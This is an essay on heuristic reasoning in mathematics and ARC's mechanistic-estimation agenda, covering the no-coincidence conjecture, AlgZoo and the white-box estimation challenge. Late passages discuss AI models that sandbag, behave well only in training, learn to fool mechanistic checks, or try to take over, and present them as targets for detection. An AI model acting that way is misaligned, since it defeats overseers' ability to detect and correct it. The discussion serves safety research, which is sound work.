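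Such stretches are rare. In 1943 Atle Selberg showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, almost all stretches of these lengths contain about as many primes as expected. One form of this conjecture is that the number of primes up to x stays about as close to its estimate as it would in a random model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November 2026, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). He had found it with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs. Selberg's theorem therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

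Older results that assumed a generalised form of the hypothesis need more than this. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) explains that Alpöge's archive also proves a generalisation for a family of related functions, so many of those results are now unconditional too. This does not settle the twin prime conjecture, because knowing how many primes there are does not show how often two of them are close together. In *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, Han (2026) interviewed the statistician Su Weijie, who had used an OpenAI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. Mathematicians can reduce 186 to 6 if they assume a generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which does not follow from the Riemann hypothesis or its usual generalisations, but going from 6 to 2 would still require a new idea.

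Number theorists kept using random models after Maier's theorem, but they learned to remove numbers with small divisors before choosing at random, as Gowers does. Christiano and his colleagues were still dissatisfied with how people decide when to trust such a model. Number theorists usually consider Cramér's version suitable only for "global" questions, and they decide informally which questions are global.

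### Believing that there is no reason

It can make sense to call a mathematical statement "probably true", even though it is either true or false and no chance is involved. Gowers illustrates this by taking five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰ and adding them to one million. Before checking, he gave the result a 7% chance of being prime, because about 7% of numbers of that size are. He got 1,006,441, which is prime. Although the number was fixed, he could treat it as a typical member of a large class.

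He thinks opinions about famous conjectures work similarly, except that the class consists of possible reasons. On this view, mathematicians believe a statement when it would be an astonishing coincidence for it to be false and they think there is probably no reason for such a coincidence. According to Gowers's no-coincidence principle, if "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it.

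Gowers's main example is the number π. Mathematicians are confident that π is normal, which means that every digit occurs a tenth of the time in the long run, every pair of digits a hundredth of the time, and so on. They are very far from a proof, and cannot even rule out that all the digits from some point on are 0s and 1s. He argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias within the first million digits. People have calculated 62.8 trillion digits and found no sign of bias. It is also hard to see what π could have to do with the number ten, the base of the decimal system.

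He admits that the part about the first million digits is less secure, because some patterns are misleading for a long time. The number e^(π√163) is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

Anyone who calculated e^(π√163) to only twelve decimal places would naturally guess that it is a whole number. It comes so close because it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of tiny terms. But here a long run of 9s eventually ends, whereas for π to fail to be normal, a pattern would have to begin after trillions of digits without one.

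### Natural statements

The principle applies only to coincidences that have a simple, natural description. Any six consecutive digits of π had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing where they do, and nobody asks why they did. But six 9s in a row appear within the first thousand digits, which Gowers calls surprising, though not surprising enough to need an explanation. A rough calculation supports him. A run could start in about 1,000 places and repeat any of ten digits, so the chance of such a run is about 1,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1%. The chance would be higher if other striking patterns, such as 123456, counted too.

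Naturalness also affects which conjectures evidence can support. Gowers invents a rival to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that powers of 2^1,000,000,000 are never the sum of two primes but all other even numbers above 2 are. Every number that computers have checked is consistent with both conjectures. But if the primes go on behaving as expected, those powers will be sums of two primes in a great many ways, and the rival is false. Because it would take no coincidence for the rival to be false, the evidence gives no reason to believe it.

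Gowers roughly equates naturalness with the absence of arbitrary constants, such as the 1,000,000,000 in the rival conjecture. He acknowledges that he has no complete definition, and that what seems natural can change as people learn more. For example, suppose someone marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, and 32 seems the obvious next number. But a little more thought shows that the number of regions can't grow faster than the fourth power of the number of points, so it can't keep doubling. The simplest formula that fits the first five numbers and stays within this limit gives 31 regions for six points, which is correct.

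Gowers gives rough figures for this. Before drawing the sixth point, he would give a 75% chance that an exact formula of this kind exists. If none exists, he would put the chance of getting 31 at about one in six. By Bayes's formula, getting 31 raises the 75% to 18/19, or about 95%. Someone who started at 50% would end up at about 86%. The two would still disagree, but by much less, and a seventh point would bring them closer.

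### Facts without reasons

Some facts may hold for no reason. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) points out that if a widely believed conjecture in the theory of computation is correct, very many true statements of logic have only extremely long proofs. A proof that long hardly counts as a good reason. For example, if some thousand-digit even number were not the sum of two primes, one could in principle prove this by trying every smaller prime, but the proof would explain very little.

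DeDeo considers two ways to reconcile this with mathematicians' experience. There may be good reasons that do not lead to short proofs. Or the no-coincidence principle may be false in general but useful in practice, because it keeps mathematicians away from truths they could never prove. The second possibility is worrying because mathematicians would rarely come across the exceptions, and so would think the principle more reliable than it is.

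However, most facts that hold for no reason are not outrageous coincidences. If a thousand short computer programs each have a 1% chance of stopping after exactly a hundred steps, about ten will do so, and none of the ten needs an explanation. A coincidence should need a reason only if it is still very unlikely after accounting for all the equally simple places where something similar could have happened. The Alignment Research Center has since turned a version of this idea into a formal conjecture.

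DeDeo's example of a possible exception is weaker than it looks. It concerns li(x), which estimates the number of primes up to x by adding up the probabilities 1/ln n. The estimate is too high for every x that anyone has checked, but in 1914 Littlewood proved that it must sometimes be too low. DeDeo suggests that the point where this first happens is a great coincidence that nobody has explained. His astronomically large upper bound for that point assumed the Riemann hypothesis, which is now a theorem, but the bound is out of date anyway. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* lists a proof that the estimate first becomes too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ or earlier.

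Mathematicians can explain why the first crossing comes so late. In effect, li(x) also counts the square of each prime as half a prime. There are 168 such squares below one million, and they account for 84 of the 130 by which li(x) is too high there. The remaining error goes up and down, and it is only very rarely large enough in the other direction to outweigh the squares. No one has found anything remarkable about the number where the first crossing occurs, but the example shows that checking 10¹⁹ cases can be less informative than understanding why they come out as they do.

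### Heuristic estimators

Logicians have exact rules for deciding whether a proof is valid, and Christiano and his colleagues wanted equally exact rules for heuristic arguments. They proposed looking for a *heuristic estimator*, an efficient program that takes the definition of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A heuristic estimator always returns an estimate and revises it when given another argument, whereas a proof checker can't settle a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. For twin primes, the estimator should return 6,250 given the first argument, and about 8,250 once it also has the arguments about divisors.

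They list six properties that a good estimator should have. One is linearity. If X and Y are quantities and a and b are fixed numbers, then the estimates should satisfy

E(aX + bY) = aE(X) + bE(Y),

whatever arguments the estimator has received. This rules out some methods that seem reasonable. Suppose an estimator always answers with the midpoint of the range that people have proved, and that A and B are each 0 or 1 but nobody can prove anything more about them. Each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) must also be 0 or 1, so the estimator gives each of them 1/2. These estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the products is always 1, so the true total is 1.

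Presuming independence everywhere does not work either. Christiano and his colleagues describe a small logical circuit that outputs 1 if exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating every step as independent gives each intermediate value a 3/8 probability of being 1, and the output a probability of 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the two values depend on a shared input and tend to agree. An estimator should be able to account for this dependence when someone points it out.

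An estimator must also reject bad arguments, which is harder. If people could revise Cramér's model by proving any facts they liked about the primes and treating everything else as random, they could reach almost any conclusion by choosing the facts carefully. Christiano and his colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They estimated that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than three-quarters of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia, but warned that they could not rule out bias in that judgement without a formal standard.

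Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate when given a correct argument. In the twin primes example, accounting for divisibility by 2 moved the estimate from 6,250 to 12,500, further from the truth, and accounting for the other divisors then brought it back down. Someone who wanted a high answer could mention 2 and leave out the rest. An estimator, or a person, therefore has to take into account who chose the arguments and what they might have left out.

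### Progress since 2022

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates for some kind of question will be too low, those estimates should already be higher.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Neyman and Xu did this work, has since adopted a more concrete aim. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how its researchers began trying in 2025 to outperform random sampling as a way to learn about neural networks' outputs. Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and tallying the results, while a mechanistic estimate would derive the answer from the network's workings. According to ARC's *matching sampling principle*, a mechanistic method should be able to estimate anything that sampling can, at least as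 well.

Rare outputs are the main reason to want such a method. If a network does something disastrous once in a billion runs, a million samples will probably not reveal it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about experiments at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that methods that look inside a network beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs. ARC then moved to simpler networks with random parameters, which are easier to prove things about. It has found fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of problem involving products of random quantities, and has launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks. Networks that companies have trained are harder because training creates relationships among their parts, and an estimator would have to find the ones that matter.

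ARC ultimately hopes to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. To do this, it will need an estimator that a model cannot fool.

### Rules for revision and something to count

Number theorists who disagree about an estimate of the number of twin primes have two advantages. They agree that a critic has to name a relationship between n and n + 2 and work out how much it changes the estimate. They can also count the pairs. If Asha had estimated 6,250 and Bruno 8,250, a computer could have settled the matter in a second, and Asha could have found out which relationship she had overlooked.

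Many arguments in alignment theory have the first advantage only in part and lack the second. In the robot example based on Alexander Turner's work, four of the six ways to arrange the rewards led the robot to stay switched on. Treating the six as equally likely is a presumption much like independence. David Thorstad's Dreamland and the reply that training makes systems care about the outside world are both reasons to revise it. But neither side has worked out how large the revision should be, and no one has counted real agents to check the presumption. Researchers could do this for small cases by training many simple agents with different rewards and recording how many avoid being switched off. That would test the presumption for simple agents, but people would still have to argue about whether advanced systems resemble them.

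ARC's problem is closer to the twin primes, because the frequency of a network's output is a definite number. For common outputs, Asha could derive an estimate from the network's workings and Bruno could check it by sampling. For very rare outputs, he could not collect enough samples, so they would have to decide how far her success with common outputs carries over. Maier's stretches of numbers are a reason for caution, because they are so rare that someone could have checked the random model on a vast number of ordinary stretches without finding it wrong.

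## Turning an intuition into a conjecture that can fail

ARC wants to estimate a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, which is possible only if that behaviour has an explanation. Trained networks are surprising in one obvious way, in that they make far fewer errors on their training data than networks with random parameters. ARC's researchers expect something in a trained network's structure to explain this, because they believe more generally that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation, a view close to Gowers's no-coincidence principle.

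*A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that when ARC's researchers discussed this intuition with other researchers, some shared it and others did not. The informal statement was hard to argue about, because believers could answer any unexplained coincidence by saying that nobody had found the reason yet, while doubters could discount explained ones on the grounds that mathematicians mostly notice the coincidences they can explain. In 2025 ARC proposed a formal version, partly to explain more concretely what its researchers believed.

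### The conjecture

A Boolean circuit turns one string of 0s and 1s into another by passing it through simple components called gates. The circuit is reversible if every gate is, which means anyone who knows the output can work out the input. A reversible circuit therefore rearranges the possible strings and never turns two different strings into the same one.

Let C be a reversible circuit on strings of 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

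The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a program V, called the verifier, that takes a circuit C and a second string π, called the advice, and answers yes or no in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size). V must meet two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is an advice string π that makes V answer yes, and the length of π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
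- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V answer yes.

The advice corresponds to Gowers's "reason". V resembles a proof checker, which must never accept a false statement, except that V may accept some circuits that lack the property.

ARC suggests a definition of "random", though it thinks the exact meaning probably doesn't matter much. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. The wiring is random, and each gate is chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

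### How unlikely the property is

If a random circuit shuffles strings like a well-mixed pack of cards, the chance that it has property P is easy to estimate:

1. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n other bits, so there are 2^(2n) such inputs.
2. Each of them produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2^(−n).
3. Treating these events as independent, the probability that none of them happens is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)), which is approximately e^(−2^n).

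For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a match, so a typical circuit has about a thousand matches. The probability that a circuit has none is about e^(−1024), or 10^(−445).

Even that is too large to rule out luck, because for n = 10 there are more than 10^4,600 ways to choose the gates. But as n grows, the probability shrinks much faster than the number of circuits grows. For n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 circuits of the suggested kind, and the probability is about 10^(−455,000), so it would be astonishing if even one of them had the property by luck.

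A circuit that flips every bit, for example, has property P because it turns n zeros at the end of the input into n ones. ARC's researchers believe that every circuit with property P has some structure that explains why it has the property, and that somebody could always describe this structure briefly enough for V to check.

V has to accept some circuits that lack property P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. The scrambled part has only 2^n possible inputs that end in n zeros, so the probability of no match is (1 − 2^(−n))^(2^n), or about 1/e. About 37% of these circuits therefore have property P without any further reason. V must accept all of those, so the untouched bits have to be sufficient grounds for acceptance, and V will then also accept similar circuits that lack the property. The second condition allows this because very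 few random circuits leave n bits untouched.

### Versions that ARC rejected

Before turning to circuits, ARC's researchers tried counting triangles. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points each, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability 1%. One expects about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand, so far more than ten million would be an outrageous coincidence. The researchers found a fast verifier for such cases, so the principle held, but they thought it held for an uninteresting reason. After similar results for other polygons, they concluded they needed a richer setting.

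They next considered ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and treated always outputting 1 as the coincidence. This failed for two reasons. Many natural kinds of random circuit nearly always compute a constant, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising. V could also run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept it if every output was 1, without any advice.

In the next version, circuits had 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that the output was never all zeros. Sampling no longer worked, because for n = 100 even a typical circuit would give all zeros only about once in 10^30 runs. But ordinary random circuits still did not behave like random functions, so ARC switched to reversible circuits, which seem to mix their inputs well.

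ARC is prepared to change the statement again if somebody finds a trivial verifier. This is reasonable, since the researchers care more about explanations than about this particular property, but it makes the conjecture easier to protect from refutation. If a critic refutes the current wording, ARC may reply that the wording was wrong. ARC accepts that this could happen, though it thinks an unsatisfying reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false.

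### Why 99% matters

A single input that produces a match proves that a circuit lacks property P. Directly checking that a circuit has the property would mean going through all 2^(2n) inputs. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" does. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is at least as hard as any problem in coNP.

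ARC shows this with a construction. Take any ordinary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit that splits its input into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. An input with z all zeros produces a match exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if D never outputs 1, in which case D is called unsatisfiable. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" here, but this is a slip and does not affect the argument.)

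If V were never allowed to accept a circuit without property P, its advice strings would be short proofs for every problem in coNP, and NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC asks for much less by allowing V to be wrong about 1% of random circuits. V can then accept evidence that would make P unsurprising, even if it doesn't prove that the circuit has P.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* considers whether the remaining 1% makes the conjecture much weaker. Suppose V accepts a circuit C. One can then construct a second circuit that has property P exactly when accepting C was not a mistake. A stricter verifier would accept C only if V accepts both circuits. Circuits with property P would always pass. If each round of this procedure eliminates a tenth of the remaining mistakes, 44 rounds will reduce an error rate of 1% to below 0.01%.

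This depends on an extra assumption, called Reduction-Regularity, that a fixed share of the mistakes will fail each time. The verifier may also become enormously slower as the permitted error shrinks. The essay's author leans towards thinking the original conjecture is false. One ARC researcher replied that the stronger version also seemed plausible, and that they did not see why the extra assumption should hold. The two still disagree about the conjecture, but they now have a specific assumption to examine.

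### What could refute it

ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, mathematicians probably can't prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to show that no circuit has property P by luck. ARC still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that very likely works.

Refuting the conjecture would also be very hard. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier that never made mistakes would exist and the conjecture would be true. Disproving it would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. Whether P and NP differ is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. (P here is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, not ARC's property.) Critics could more realistically hope to show that the conjecture conflicts with something else that most complexity theorists believe. The conjecture can therefore fail, but probably less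 decisively than Kempe's proof about maps did.

The estimate of e^(−2^n) also relies on random reversible circuits behaving like random shuffles. Gowers conjectured that nobody who runs a sufficiently deep random circuit for a reasonable amount of time could distinguish it from a random shuffle. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker result. For certain arrangements of gates, the outputs for any k inputs look almost exactly as they would under a random shuffle, provided the circuit is deep enough for that k.

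Even k = 2 is enough to show that property P is rare. The number of matches then has a mean of 2^n and a variance of about 2^n, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of no match is at most about 2^(−n). For n = 10 this bound is about one in 1,024, which is well below the 1% that the conjecture allows but far above 10^(−445).

Some cryptographers had hoped that weak results of this kind would imply the strong one. They conjectured in 2004 that if a shuffle made of simple local steps looks random on any four inputs, it will look random to every efficient observer. *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) disproved this with a specially designed step, and its counterexample works for any fixed number of inputs. It did not refute Gowers's own conjecture, because ordinary random gates lack that special design. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum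 processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, October 2026) described Gowers's conjecture as "wide open" and noted that a proof would imply that P and NP differ. ARC's assumption has therefore not been refuted, but it has one less argument in its favour.

### From circuits to neural networks

ARC wants to explain neural networks rather than reversible circuits, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for networks that could replace the circuits in the conjecture. The networks needed random parameters and almost unrelated outputs for different inputs, because if the outputs were related, a coincidence across many inputs would not be surprising.

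They found that this depends on the activation function, the rule that each neuron applies to its signal. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU's average output is about 0.40 when its input is a standard bell-curve variable. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that, in very wide networks with suitable settings, the outputs for different inputs become unrelated as depth increases exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU is therefore enough. Their formula gives these correlations between the signals for two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5:

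| Activation function | Start | One layer later | Two layers later | Three layers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| ReLU minus 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

A deep random network with ordinary ReLU treats all inputs much alike. With the shifted version, it behaves more like a random function. Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new coincidence for such networks, in which no input from a chosen set makes all the outputs negative. They did not construct a verifier, and their result may require the width to grow exponentially with the depth, but their proposal brings the conjecture closer to what ARC studies.

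They suggest that if the original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect to find them inside AI models, but this doesn't follow. The conjecture is false if every verifier that rarely accepts random circuits misses some circuits with property P, and those could be very rare. Whether training produces such circuits is a separate question.

### The matching sampling principle

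The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved towards a claim it can test by measuring errors. Its paper *AlgZoo* states the matching sampling principle more exactly. The claim is roughly that there is a mechanistic procedure that, given suitable advice, has a mean squared error no higher than that of random sampling for any given amount of computation.

ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It illustrates the rule with the problem of estimating the average score of the numbers below 2^30 (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

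Suppose someone checks 1,000 of the numbers at random and gets 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated. Under those presumptions, the 1,000 known scores give no information about the rest, so it still estimates the rest at zero and its answer is 40 ÷ 2^30, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. Mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common in the long run, but ARC knew of no proof that different numbers' scores are unrelated. If that second presumption had been badly wrong, the mechanistic estimator would have kept its mistake while a sampler corrected it. ARC claims that in such a case somebody could always fix the estimate by supplying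 an argument as advice.

Here the principle depends on the no-coincidence intuition. A general method might do well on random networks without advice, but it would need advice about the structure that training adds. ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and says that continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Networks with ten parameters

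AlgZoo is a collection of very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, that ARC published as test cases. The family ARC has studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and finds the second-largest number in a list of two, which is the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, and ARC worked out why. The network calculates a weighted difference between the two numbers and answers according to its sign. The weights depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. The sign is always right in four of the regions. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in thin slivers where the numbers are almost equal. Those slivers make up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of all cases, or one in 13,000. Estimating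 the error rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

ARC also has a stricter test, called surprise accounting, for whether an explanation is complete. It adds up how surprising the facts that the explanation relies on are, in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. For the 10-parameter network, ARC counted 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of parameters, 4 for comparisons of weights, and 22 for the two close matches. The explanation is complete if training had to do about 40 bits' worth of selection to find the network, which ARC thinks is plausible.

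A network with 32 parameters, which works on lists of three numbers, was harder, but ARC roughly matched sampling and thinks it more or less understands the network. The approach failed on the next network ARC studied closely, which has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3% of the time. The researchers identified a few neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one number left out. Using this idea, they built a larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons did not correspond to those in the handmade one, so the researchers still did not fully know how the trained network does the task, and they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of its accuracy.

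ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough. In August 2026, Christiano still described explaining the AlgZoo models as a future milestone. The networks in today's chatbots have billions of parameters or more.

### A contest that sampling led

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to handle random networks first and then adapt its methods to each step of training. It already had methods that beat sampling on very wide random networks, but they broke down as the number of layers grew. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to do better. Each entrant's program had to read a random network's parameters and estimate its average outputs within a limited amount of computation. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, scored each program on its error and gave a bonus for using less of the allowed computation.

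Contestants could use sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid it entirely. The warm-up round in the spring of 2026 used networks with 8 layers, and the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's method. This method calculates statistics such as the average and spread of the signals in one layer, then uses them to calculate the same statistics for the next. For Phase 1 the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers. They knew ARC's algorithms did poorly at that depth and hoped somebody would find something better.

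At that depth, sampling did best. The leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on it, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary that used a language model to help digest the entries, reports that the best published mechanistic estimator had about eight times the error of a sampling method that chose its inputs very carefully. Careful choice explains part of the gap, since plain random sampling had more than twice the error of the careful kind in one team's comparison. The mechanistic estimator's error would still have been roughly three times that of plain sampling.

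ARC's expectation about the best algorithms did not come true in Phase 1, but the mechanistic entries were still useful. The same estimator had less than a quarter of the error of ARC's earlier method at 32 layers. Using a mechanistic analysis of the first nine layers to correct a sampling estimate also reduced the error by about 18%.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, to make mechanistic methods like those of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) more competitive. That makes sense in a contest meant to improve those methods, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic entries for a separate prize. But the change would make a mechanistic win in Phase 2 weaker evidence for the matching sampling principle, because the principle is supposed to hold at any depth. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, with winners due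 on 15 November.

No contest result could disprove the principle, because a better procedure may exist that nobody entered. The results are more direct evidence of how hard such procedures are to find.

### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he divided its plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He called this philosophically bold but very likely true, because in mathematics and physics people have eventually understood almost every surprising result well enough to predict it. The second is that people can find good explanations for neural networks with reasonable resources. He put the odds of this at less than 50–50.

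The second bet concerns how the compute needed to explain a network grows compared with the compute needed to train it. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the interesting patterns they discover by hand without needing an automated search. Training now finds far more complicated patterns automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search can find the explanations. ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster with network size than those of training.

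Christiano estimated that ARC had about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. Besides winning these bets, ARC would have to extend its methods to networks trained on real-world data and use them to answer questions that sampling can't, all before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thought ARC might discover within 6 to 12 months that its approach was wrong, a period that ends between February and August 2027. Few of the theorists in earlier disputes gave a date by which they might know they were wrong.

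The no-coincidence conjecture concerns the first bet. If it is true, one kind of coincidence in one kind of circuit has a short explanation, or at least a short piece of advice that V accepts. That would be encouraging, but Christiano's bet covers every computational phenomenon. ARC also concedes that the advice might not point to any structure a person would recognise as a reason.

If the conjecture is false, the first bet is undermined as Christiano states it, because some outrageous coincidences would have no explanation of the kind ARC wants. ARC says that it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. It would not have to, because training might produce only networks that have explanations, even if somebody could construct circuits that don't. But ARC would need a new argument for this, since it could no longer rely on a universal principle.

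Neither outcome would settle the second bet, because the conjecture only requires that the advice exists, even if nobody can find it. This difference is worth taking seriously because most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. The person who scrambled it could still explain how it works, but someone with only the finished code could not recover the explanation. ARC's answer is to watch a network throughout training and record each piece of structure as it appears. If that works, the second bet could succeed even though someone who saw only the final parameters could not find the same explanation.

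In the terms used for priority disputes, the conjecture is part of ARC's truth claim, and the AlgZoo networks and the contest test ARC's tractability claim. Suppose Asha thinks explanations always exist and Bruno doubts that anyone can find them. A convincing verifier would give Bruno little reason to change his mind. A good estimate for the 432-parameter network should give him more, as should a method for finding such estimates automatically.

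### Whether alignment is in the computation

ARC could win both bets and still not know what to look for. One reader of Christiano's announcement argued that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, and what happens as a result, rather than a property of the model alone. For example, to judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, we need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether a change in circumstances justified doing something else, because the same action could be helpful in one office and negligent in another. Even with a complete account of the model's computation, we would not know which of its features matter for this judgment.

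The reader accepted that mechanistic explanations could provide strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system used data it was not allowed to use. The objection is therefore about applicability, and it would stand even if somebody proved the conjecture.

Christiano did not answer this reader directly, but his replies to others show how he would approach the problem. Someone asked what ARC's kind of explanation would reveal about a chess program that had decided not to play well. Christiano said that one would ask how likely the program was to win a particular game, and the estimate would be lower when it wasn't trying. He said nobody would ever read "the model is not trying" in the results. Similarly, one could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take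 over.

This way, people don't have to define alignment inside the network, only a question about what they would observe. It works less well if a model could take over without an investigation noticing. Christiano acknowledged this and suggested asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. He thought answers to such questions would get ARC most of what it wants, though they would be "far from bulletproof". To go further, ARC would need a way to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe, such as the presence of a diamond rather than a picture of one. He has ideas about how to do this but said they are far from complete.

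Another reader asked why a model trained to satisfy mechanistic checks wouldn't learn to fool them, as it might learn to fool ordinary tests. Christiano replied that a model can behave perfectly in every situation that occurs in training and differently elsewhere, and no score based on its training behaviour would reveal this. A mechanistic estimate could, because it would cover how the same computation behaves in other situations. That is a good reason to want such estimates, but it assumes ARC can make them accurate enough that training does not exploit their errors.

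ARC agrees that it needs something from outside the network. Its 2026 account of the agenda lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient, meaning a mathematically defined way to score a model's outputs or their effects on the world, and describes it as the most neglected part of the plan. The reader's objection is strongest against anyone who expects that ingredient to come from the explanations. It is weaker against the more modest aim of estimating how often a model will do something nearly everyone would call a catastrophe, because people can agree on many such cases without agreeing on what a manager meant.

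## Later proof, refutation and events

Paul Christiano may learn by August 2027 whether ARC's approach is wrong. Mathematicians have followed intuitions for much longer than that before learning whether they were right. A theorist who asks others to trust a hunch is appealing to a kind of judgement that has a track record. That record grew quickly in 2026, when AI systems began to settle famous conjectures within weeks of one another.

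### The physicists' number

In 1991 mathematicians and physicists disagreed about how many curves of degree three lie on a typical quintic threefold, a shape described by an equation of degree five. Mathematicians already knew that such a shape contains 2,875 straight lines and 609,250 curves of degree two. For degree three, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme used a computer program based on established geometry and got 2,682,549,425. Philip Candelas and three other physicists got 317,206,375.

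Candelas and his fellow physicists used mirror symmetry, an idea from string theory in which two differently shaped spaces produce the same physics. A count that is very hard on one space becomes a manageable calculation on its partner. They could not prove that the calculation had to match the count, but their formula gave a count for every degree, starting with 2,875 and 609,250.

Ellingsrud and Strømme then found a mistake in their program, and the corrected version gave 317,206,375. Later in the 1990s Alexander Givental proved the physicists' formula, as did Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau.

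Two unrelated methods are very unlikely to agree on a nine-digit number by luck, so the match was excellent evidence for the formula even before anyone proved it. The match was not evidence that the universe is made of strings, because the formula would be true either way. If an alignment theorist's conjecture passed an equally strong test, that would support the claim that it is true but not the claim that it is applicable.

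### Two patterns that broke

In 1897 Franz Mertens made a conjecture about a score much like the one ARC uses to explain mechanistic estimates. A whole number scores +1 if it is the product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is the product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. The numbers from 1 to 10 score 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to −1. Mertens conjectured that for every n above 1, the sum of the first n scores, M(n), lies strictly between −√n and √n. By 1985 people had checked almost eight billion cases, and beyond the first few hundred, M(n) never got 60% of the way to either limit.

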